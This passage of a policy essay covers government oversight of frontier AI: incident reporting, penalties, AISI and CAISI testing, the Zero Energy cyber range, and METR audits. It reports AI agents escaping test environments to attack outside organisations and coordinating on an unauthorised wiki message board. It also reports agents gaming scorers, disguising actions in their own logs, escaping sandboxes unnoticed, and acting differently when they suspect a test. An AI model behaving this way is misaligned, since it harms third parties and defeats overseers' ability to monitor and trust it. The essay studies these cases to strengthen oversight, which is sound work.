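A fixed list of tests doesn't stop a developer from running many others and reporting only the best results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test. If the developer runs ten independent tests, the chance that the model looks safe on at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An official who sees only that result will be reassured, when a list of all ten would show that the model looked dangerous on most of them. So developers should have to list every test they ran for a dangerous capability, including tests they abandoned.

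The example also works only if nobody fakes a score or leaves a test off the list, so in practice somebody has to check the list against the developer's own records. Belfield's last item helps because a company that has named its testers before training will find it harder to leave them out afterwards.

Penalties have to be large enough to deter developers from hiding bad results. If reporting a bad result would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million, and the chance of getting caught hiding it is one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million for hiding the result to cost more, on average, than reporting it. If audits raise the chance to one in two, the threshold falls to $100 million. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is far below both thresholds, though a company would also have to consider lawsuits and its reputation. The EU's maximum fine could deter a large developer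 even at the lower chance of detection.

The main danger of these remedies is that they may discourage testing, because a developer that must report every bad result has a reason not to look for any. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest assuring companies about how officials will use the information, perhaps with some protection from liability. Requiring tests also helps, because developers then can't skip them to avoid finding bad results.

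### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on the 21st, and Anthropic announced on the 30th that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had already told the European Commission privately. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August 2. On July 23, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of "good collaboration" with OpenAI, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

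Outside researchers revealed another case. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for programmers as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, EFE reports. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. According to Hennis, Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly.

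Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file this report, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the wiki was dormant. But in another case, known as RubyGems, the Commission said OpenAI had sent no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Because the threshold is unclear, officials can't infer much from the absence of a report.

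By October, the Commission wanted more information than OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office judged their disclosed documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. The Commission received their answers on November 24.

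On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. But the Act also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do so. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty may not extend to future incidents.

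California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more trouble getting answers. He opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued the company on November 16, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

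No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including detailed technical and independent reports. It also said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can publish a great deal about one incident without telling officials enough about the other 79.

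The voluntary disclosures gave the Commission early warning, which is very valuable when other companies may be running similar tests. They were less useful for learning how often such incidents happen. To find that out, officials needed to ask specific questions and have the power to require answers.

California may now require developers to report more kinds of incidents. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Jefferson Public Radio reports. The recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and independent checks during training as well as after release. OpenAI has also asked California to require developers to monitor models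 in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but perhaps not the agents' use of the German wiki.

### Cost, trade secrets and unread reports

When SB 53 passed, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that it made developers spend time and money "preparing for hypothetical risks". The incidents of 2026 have weakened the claim that the risks are hypothetical. Belfield responds to the cost objection by arguing that companies already have the information, because they know a frontier training run's dates, compute and location before they start it. Even a million dollars of paperwork would add only 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million model.

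Duplication is a more reasonable complaint. A developer with customers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU may soon have to report one incident four times, under different definitions and deadlines. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that redundant requests may lower the quality of the information companies share. SB 53 offers a partial remedy by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own (statute text at Counsel Stack), but there is no such federal law yet.

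Companies also worry about trade secrets. From the dates and compute of a training run, a rival could infer when to expect a new model and roughly how good it will be. Belfield proposes that companies publish less and give the full details only to governments. For example, a company could state publicly that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell officials which standard it has reached and how. The details could still leak, and the risk grows as more offices hold copies.

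Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers report. The researchers who studied the German wiki could use its public edit history, but they could not compare their count with what OpenAI had told the Commission. Training plans and security details should probably stay with governments. There is much less reason to withhold a list of the tests a developer has run or the number of incidents it has had, because neither would help a rival much.

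The third objection is that officials won't read what they receive. If each of the 30 or so providers the Commission wrote to had answered with 200 pages, the AI Office would have had 6,000 pages to read. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of one policy manager and two technical experts for their British pilot. Two experts reading 50 pages a day each would need 60 working days, and several of the models would be out of date by then.

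More staff and standard forms would help. The Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Officials can also ask for less detail about less serious events. If California lowered its threshold and required a full report within 15 days for every loss of control, a company with 80 incidents would have to write 80 reports, and officials could leave the important one unread. It would be better to require full reports for serious incidents and a short quarterly log of near misses, with a rule that officials look more closely when several entries are similar.

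Kolt and colleagues add that whoever receives the reports needs the technical skill to understand them, the security to protect them, and the legal authority and independence to act on them. An emergency services office has experience with urgent warnings, but may have to hire people who can tell a harmless quirk in a model from an early sign of danger. Without that expertise, the office is unlikely to ask follow-up questions about the reports, and developers will notice.

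## Testing models inside government

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. Its testers can choose their own questions, draw on classified knowledge of real threats and run the same test on several companies' models. They still need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, because nobody else has a copy.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the UK institute worked in 2024, about a year after it began testing. AISI thought the science of testing was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. It could use tests to check a company's claims, find weaknesses the company had missed and warn the government about what was coming.

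### From agreement to retest

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and a government wants to know whether criminals could use it to break into company networks. They first agree on which version the testers will get, how long they will have it, and who will see the results. The version matters because the developer may keep training the model during testing.

They also have to agree on the level of access.

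| Access | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, with safeguards on | What an ordinary user can get from the model, and how much work a jailbreak takes | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| The model without its safeguards | What it could do for someone with a jailbreak or a stolen copy | Whether the safeguards would have stopped that person |
| Permission to train it further | What it could do after extra training on a specialist task | Results of training that the testers lack the data or time to try |
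| Internal documents and the model's written reasoning | Which tests the developer ran, and how the model went about a task | Whatever the developer has left out |

Testers next describe the threat, which AISI calls risk modelling. They write down, step by step, how someone could cause harm, and then look for the abilities that would help at each step. If testers are worried about an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like one, and AISI suggests copying them from recordings of real beginners. AISI also found that a model's results can differ greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area doesn't rule out a good score in another. AISI aimed to decide before testing which results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

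Testing then goes in stages, and a worrying result at one stage leads to the next. The first stage uses automated tests and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. These tests cover many topics, but AISI has low confidence in their accuracy. The second stage takes another one to two weeks and adds manual elicitation and some probing by experts. The third takes several weeks and can include a human uplift study, which directly measures how much the model improves what people can do. For example, researchers could give two groups of beginners the same harmless laboratory problem, letting one group use the model while the other has only a search engine. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second solve it, the gain is 25 percentage points. A model that caused concern at every stage could easily need five weeks of testing, which is nearly all the time available before the example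 release.

Elicitation takes up much of this effort. Testers should develop their prompts and tools on practice tasks and save the real tasks for the final test. Otherwise they may tune their methods to the real tasks and overestimate the model's capabilities.

A score also needs a baseline, because solving 40% of a set of exercises could be alarming or unremarkable depending on how well people or earlier models do. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. Human baselines are harder to set because people's scores depend on their skill, how long they have, whether they can go online and whether they are paid to try hard.

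The testers then report to the developer, which can fix problems before release, and to other parts of government. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had until then shared its results mainly with these two groups.

Testing continues after a model's release. AISI lists several reasons to retest a model, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, and outside research that gives users better ways to bring out its abilities. A retest can produce a very different result. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an AISI network test in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. But with so few attempts, chance alone would give the later version six or more of the nine successes almost one time in five, even if the two versions were equally capable.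 Safeguards also need retesting, and OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks that people found in earlier ones.

### The British and American testers

AISI and CAISI do similar work, and neither can force a developer to hand over a model. They differ greatly in size. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares their resources and the findings developers have credited to them.

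| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | A directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements; no direct regulatory powers | Voluntary agreements; no law sets out its duties |
| Money | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15 million in 2026 |
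| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, but with highly regarded experts |
| Evaluations | More than 30 frontier models by December 2025 | Testing continues, but the administration stopped it from publishing assessments in June 2026 |
| Findings credited in OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable | Several vulnerabilities | None |

AISI's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The ratios in the table suggest that AISI has up to twice as much money per employee. This helps it pay for testing, since developers charge for tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and one test can use tens of millions of them.

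The last row of the table is only a rough measure of quality, because developers write these documents, often called system cards, and decide whom to credit. CAISI may also have found things that it could report only in secret. Still, AISI has more people looking, which very likely affects what they find.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, widened the range of models it could test. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these agreements, without explanation. The agreements may still be in effect. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, but outsiders can no longer easily check what the companies agreed to.

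CAISI has also had trouble with its own government. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write CAISI's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to dismantle, but the centre would still have much less money than AISI, and developers could still refuse its requests.

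### The network test of December 2026

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. Until this year the ranges were fairly easy targets because they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and their builders planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company.

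AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, network management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The builders did not plant a way in. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. They had no login details or internet access.

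AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Range | Successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not comparable |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not comparable |
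| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

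Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this range would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because that older model never succeeded on the same network. AISI also saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

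A configuration error in the test network gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold, so they didn't have to get past the company's outer machines first. AISI plans to correct this in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No person or AI system monitored the network or responded to alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and entirely on-site, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

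The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a description of the models' ability, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have defenders and which an attacker would have to break into from outside.

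Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* explains that the simulated result matters because many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

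That is probably enough for an official deciding whether to warn hospitals and power companies. A warning has little downside, and the NCSC's advice, such as fixing flaws within hours and taking old systems offline, would be sound even if the models were weaker than they look. Haigh also expected open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, which would leave defenders months to prepare.

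The result is less decisive on whether the models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One way to meet it is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its findings support OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold. The models were given only a goal and found their own route, but the setup error let them skip the start of the attack, and the targets were hardened only in some respects. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reported that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

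### How tests mislead

A tighter token budget could have produced a very different result on Zero Energy. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, while AISI had allowed models up to 50 million in its earlier expert-level exercises. If AISI had kept that limit and counted tokens in the same way, at least half of the successful runs would have failed. An official might then have read that the model solved the range in fewer than half of its attempts, when it could solve it every time with the larger budget.

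Readers can detect weak elicitation of this kind from the testing details in a report. A good report gives the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools available and how much time the testers spent improving them. It also records whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, because in that case the score depends on the budget as much as on the model.

A test that is too easy hides differences between the most capable models. In Irregular's tests of simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, but on Zero Energy, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. Saturated tests are easy to spot because several models score close to 100% and differ only in speed or cost. Zero Energy took five months to build and was saturated the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use it to check whether another company's model has caught up, but not to measure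 how much further the Astra models could go.

Errors in the setup are harder to see from outside. AISI disclosed its own, but readers could not have detected them from a table of successes alone. The best signs of careful testing are a plain account of the starting conditions, the number of runs the testers threw out and why, and evidence that someone read the logs. If a report lists no faults, the testers may not have looked for any.

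A badly designed test can also hurt people outside it. In July, AISI ran 122 tests of seven models on two ranges, with internet access to give the models the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, its model Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests. The pause was justified, but it meant the British government learned less about the most dangerous abilities of new models for about two months.

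Evaluators are constantly short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid releases and rising computing costs are straining them just as models get harder to measure. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, shortly before the model's release. Twelve runs of about 15 hours come to roughly 185 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days. A computer test can be done this quickly because it can run on many machines overnight, but a human uplift study can't, because people need weeks to learn and practise. A reader can check for this problem by comparing the test dates with the release date and seeing whether slower kinds of tests are missing.

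Even when a test is sound, a percentage can mislead if it leaves out some runs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape the weakest of several simulated sandboxes (closed-off computer environments). A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% (45% of the remaining 36%). A report should give both figures, because the first is a better measure of the model's ability and the second of what happened when AISI asked it to escape.

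### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

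The figure covers only one model in one pre-release test of behaviour, and is not direct evidence about tests of ability or ordinary use. It also counts cases in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not this changed its behaviour.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, an official can't tell which way to adjust the other results.

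OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a case in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test may rank models correctly but give a wrong estimate of how often they will misbehave.

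In capability tests, evaluation awareness casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones, because a model can fail on purpose but can't break into a network by pretending to. The Zero Energy successes are still valid even if the models knew they were in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are a little less certain, though nothing suggests that it held back.

A model may do something harmful in a test because it assumes that no real people will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this after AISI's July incident. In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in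 other companies' models. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the model's assumption was wrong in July and its actions harmed real people.

Testers can spot when a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, but this method is getting less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of about 6 minutes. A model that can do this might also suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

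Testers who take evaluation awareness seriously report how often the model suspected it was being tested and how they measured this. They also compare the model's behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same task, or in tests and real use. If a report on a recent model doesn't mention evaluation awareness, officials should ask whether the testers looked for it.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

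All this work depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI could run Zero Energy before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and with the model's cyber safeguards off, because OpenAI allowed it. A developer that wants its model to do well against real attackers benefits from helping, because it gets free work from experts, some of whom know about classified threats, and can fix problems before customers find them.

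Forcing developers to help may produce less information than voluntary cooperation. California's attorney general said, for example, that the state's subpoenas to OpenAI yielded little beyond public material. A developer legally required to provide a model could send it late, with safeguards on and no engineer to help, and still comply with a loosely written law.

The value of a test depends heavily on the share of dangerous models it catches. In the earlier example of a government that sees a 10% chance of danger, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models is worth about 30 per model, and one that catches 40% is worth nothing. If half of all developers volunteer for the better test, the average value is about 15 per model, which is more than the government would gain from a law that gave it the worse test for every model.

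But this comparison assumes that models whose developers refuse testing are no more dangerous than the others. They are probably more dangerous, because a developer with an alarming model has the most to lose from a test. It can decline, offer an older version, or grant access so late that testers have time only for automated tests. Government testers who fear losing access may also soften their wording without being asked.

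Officials can easily make developers' refusals more visible by publishing which models their testers examined, when, and with what access, even if the findings stay secret. If four leading developers give AISI early access to models without safeguards and a fifth doesn't, ministers can ask the fifth why. The public record is incomplete. AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, and says it expects to test other companies' models in future. Until it does, nobody can tell from this test whether OpenAI's models are ahead or were just tested first.

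A stronger remedy would be a law setting the minimum access that developers must give government testers. For the most capable models, it could require access several weeks before release, with safeguards removed and enough computing time to run the tests properly. Developers could still offer more voluntarily, but some that now cooperate fully might drop to the legal minimum, so that minimum would have to be enough for a useful test. The law would also need testers able to use the access, and CAISI, on $15 million a year, could make only limited use of a right to examine every frontier model.

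## Using independent evaluators and auditors

Governments can also learn about frontier models from independent evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the government. They include companies, such as the security firm Irregular, and nonprofits, such as METR. Even a country with official testers has reasons to use them. A government can stop its own testers from publishing, as the US administration did with CAISI, but would find it much harder to silence a private group.

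### What outsiders add

Most outside work is capability testing, trend measurement or auditing. Capability testers use their own methods, so officials can compare their results with those of other testers. For example, Irregular's simulated attacks barely separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's harder network separated them completely. Officials who see both results learn that the two models differ mainly on difficult targets.

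A nonprofit can also work with companies that wouldn't open their systems to one another. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' written reasoning.

Measuring a trend requires someone to repeat the same measurement for years, even when the results are awkward for a company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express). If the new pace continues, progress that once took two years will take about 9 to 16 months, leaving less time to prepare defences. However, METR relied on Anthropic for the scores, which came from the company's own version of a public index.

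Auditors check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a report that Anthropic published in August. METR, which also read a private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating. An official who read only the public version would have judged the current risk correctly but worried too little about the next models.

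METR sells no models and relies on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, nearly five times CAISI's budget for 2026. But a group that raises money to study AI risks has some reason to find them, so officials should examine its evidence as closely as a developer's.

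### What an audit lets an official conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims". Auditors would also judge a company's systems and practices against relevant standards, and would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including its internal models, its information security and how managers make safety decisions. An audit that covered only released models could have missed most of what went wrong at Hugging Face, because the main model involved was internal.

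The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What auditors do | What an official could conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is accurate and complete | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
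| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The company's safety practices broadly match its claims, though it could still hide something | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions on trust and examine the full range of systems and processes | The main claims hold up with little need to take the company's word, but a determined deception might succeed | Not yet feasible |
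| AAL-4 | Check enough to rule out significant deception | The claims hold up even if the company tried to mislead the auditors | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit may be enough for a minister who wants to know whether a model can reliably summarise letters from the public. A minister who suspects that a company is hiding a dangerous internal model would need an AAL-4 audit to settle the question. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit, so the minister would have to use other evidence, such as staff reports or documents demanded under legal powers.

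Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding that a filter blocks requests for malware would lapse if the developer replaced the filter. Otherwise, a company could keep citing an audit of a system it no longer runs.

Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the paper's proposals. This is a reason to examine the proposed standards carefully, but it doesn't weaken the case for checking companies' claims.

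An earlier proposal, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), focuses more on the model and on what makes outside scrutiny effective. It lists six requirements under the name ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means looking for unknown problems as well as running standard tests. The paper uses Volkswagen as a warning, because the company designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. It describes the ideal evaluator as more like a scientist than an auditor. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on checking claims against standards, though they too want auditors to choose their own methods.

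Expectations about how long evaluation should take have changed. Anderljung and colleagues noted that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release, and recommended at least as long for 2023's frontier models. AISI's hardest network test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days.

ASPIRE's account of independence has held up better over time. It judges independence by who chooses and pays the evaluators, who sets their questions and methods, who controls their access, and who decides what happens to their results. If the developer does all four, the evaluator is independent in name only.

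### The review of OpenAI's agents

Soon after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

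About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are like this, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a software flaw is exploitable. The agents started looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully disguised actions in their own records, all in small experiments. Based on these findings, officials could ask every developer how many of its test tasks are impossible and whether its agents can alter their own logs.

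The investigators also checked whether OpenAI's data was complete. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Officials who receive data from a company could use the same method if they have two sets of records to compare.

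OpenAI kept much of the control that ASPIRE says a developer should give up. It chose the investigators, set the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigation also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR found that it had removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

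The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved and searching the training data.

They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% of the agents. It made errors that they sometimes missed for a while, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that it lied, but wasn't confident it would have caught a lie. Another developer's model would have been safer, though OpenAI might not have wanted its transcripts on a competitor's servers.

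The report is good evidence of what the agents did over those few days in July, but much weaker evidence of how likely OpenAI's agents are to do something similar again.

### Wider access at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic promised METR much broader access to investigate incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. Anthropic said the agreement would initially last eight weeks, with more time if METR needed it. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff could share confidential information with it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

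Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR before the review began, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Developers probably check their records more carefully when they expect an outsider to read them.

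In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. The researchers could not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may criticise these publicly but not reveal what was redacted. This access seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1.

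METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier will give evaluators more information and let them publish without approval.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR has similar access but less authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can't order the company to change anything.

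### Who chooses and pays

Governments can leave these arrangements to developers, license the evaluators or use research centres that they already fund.

| Arrangement | Conflict of interest | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
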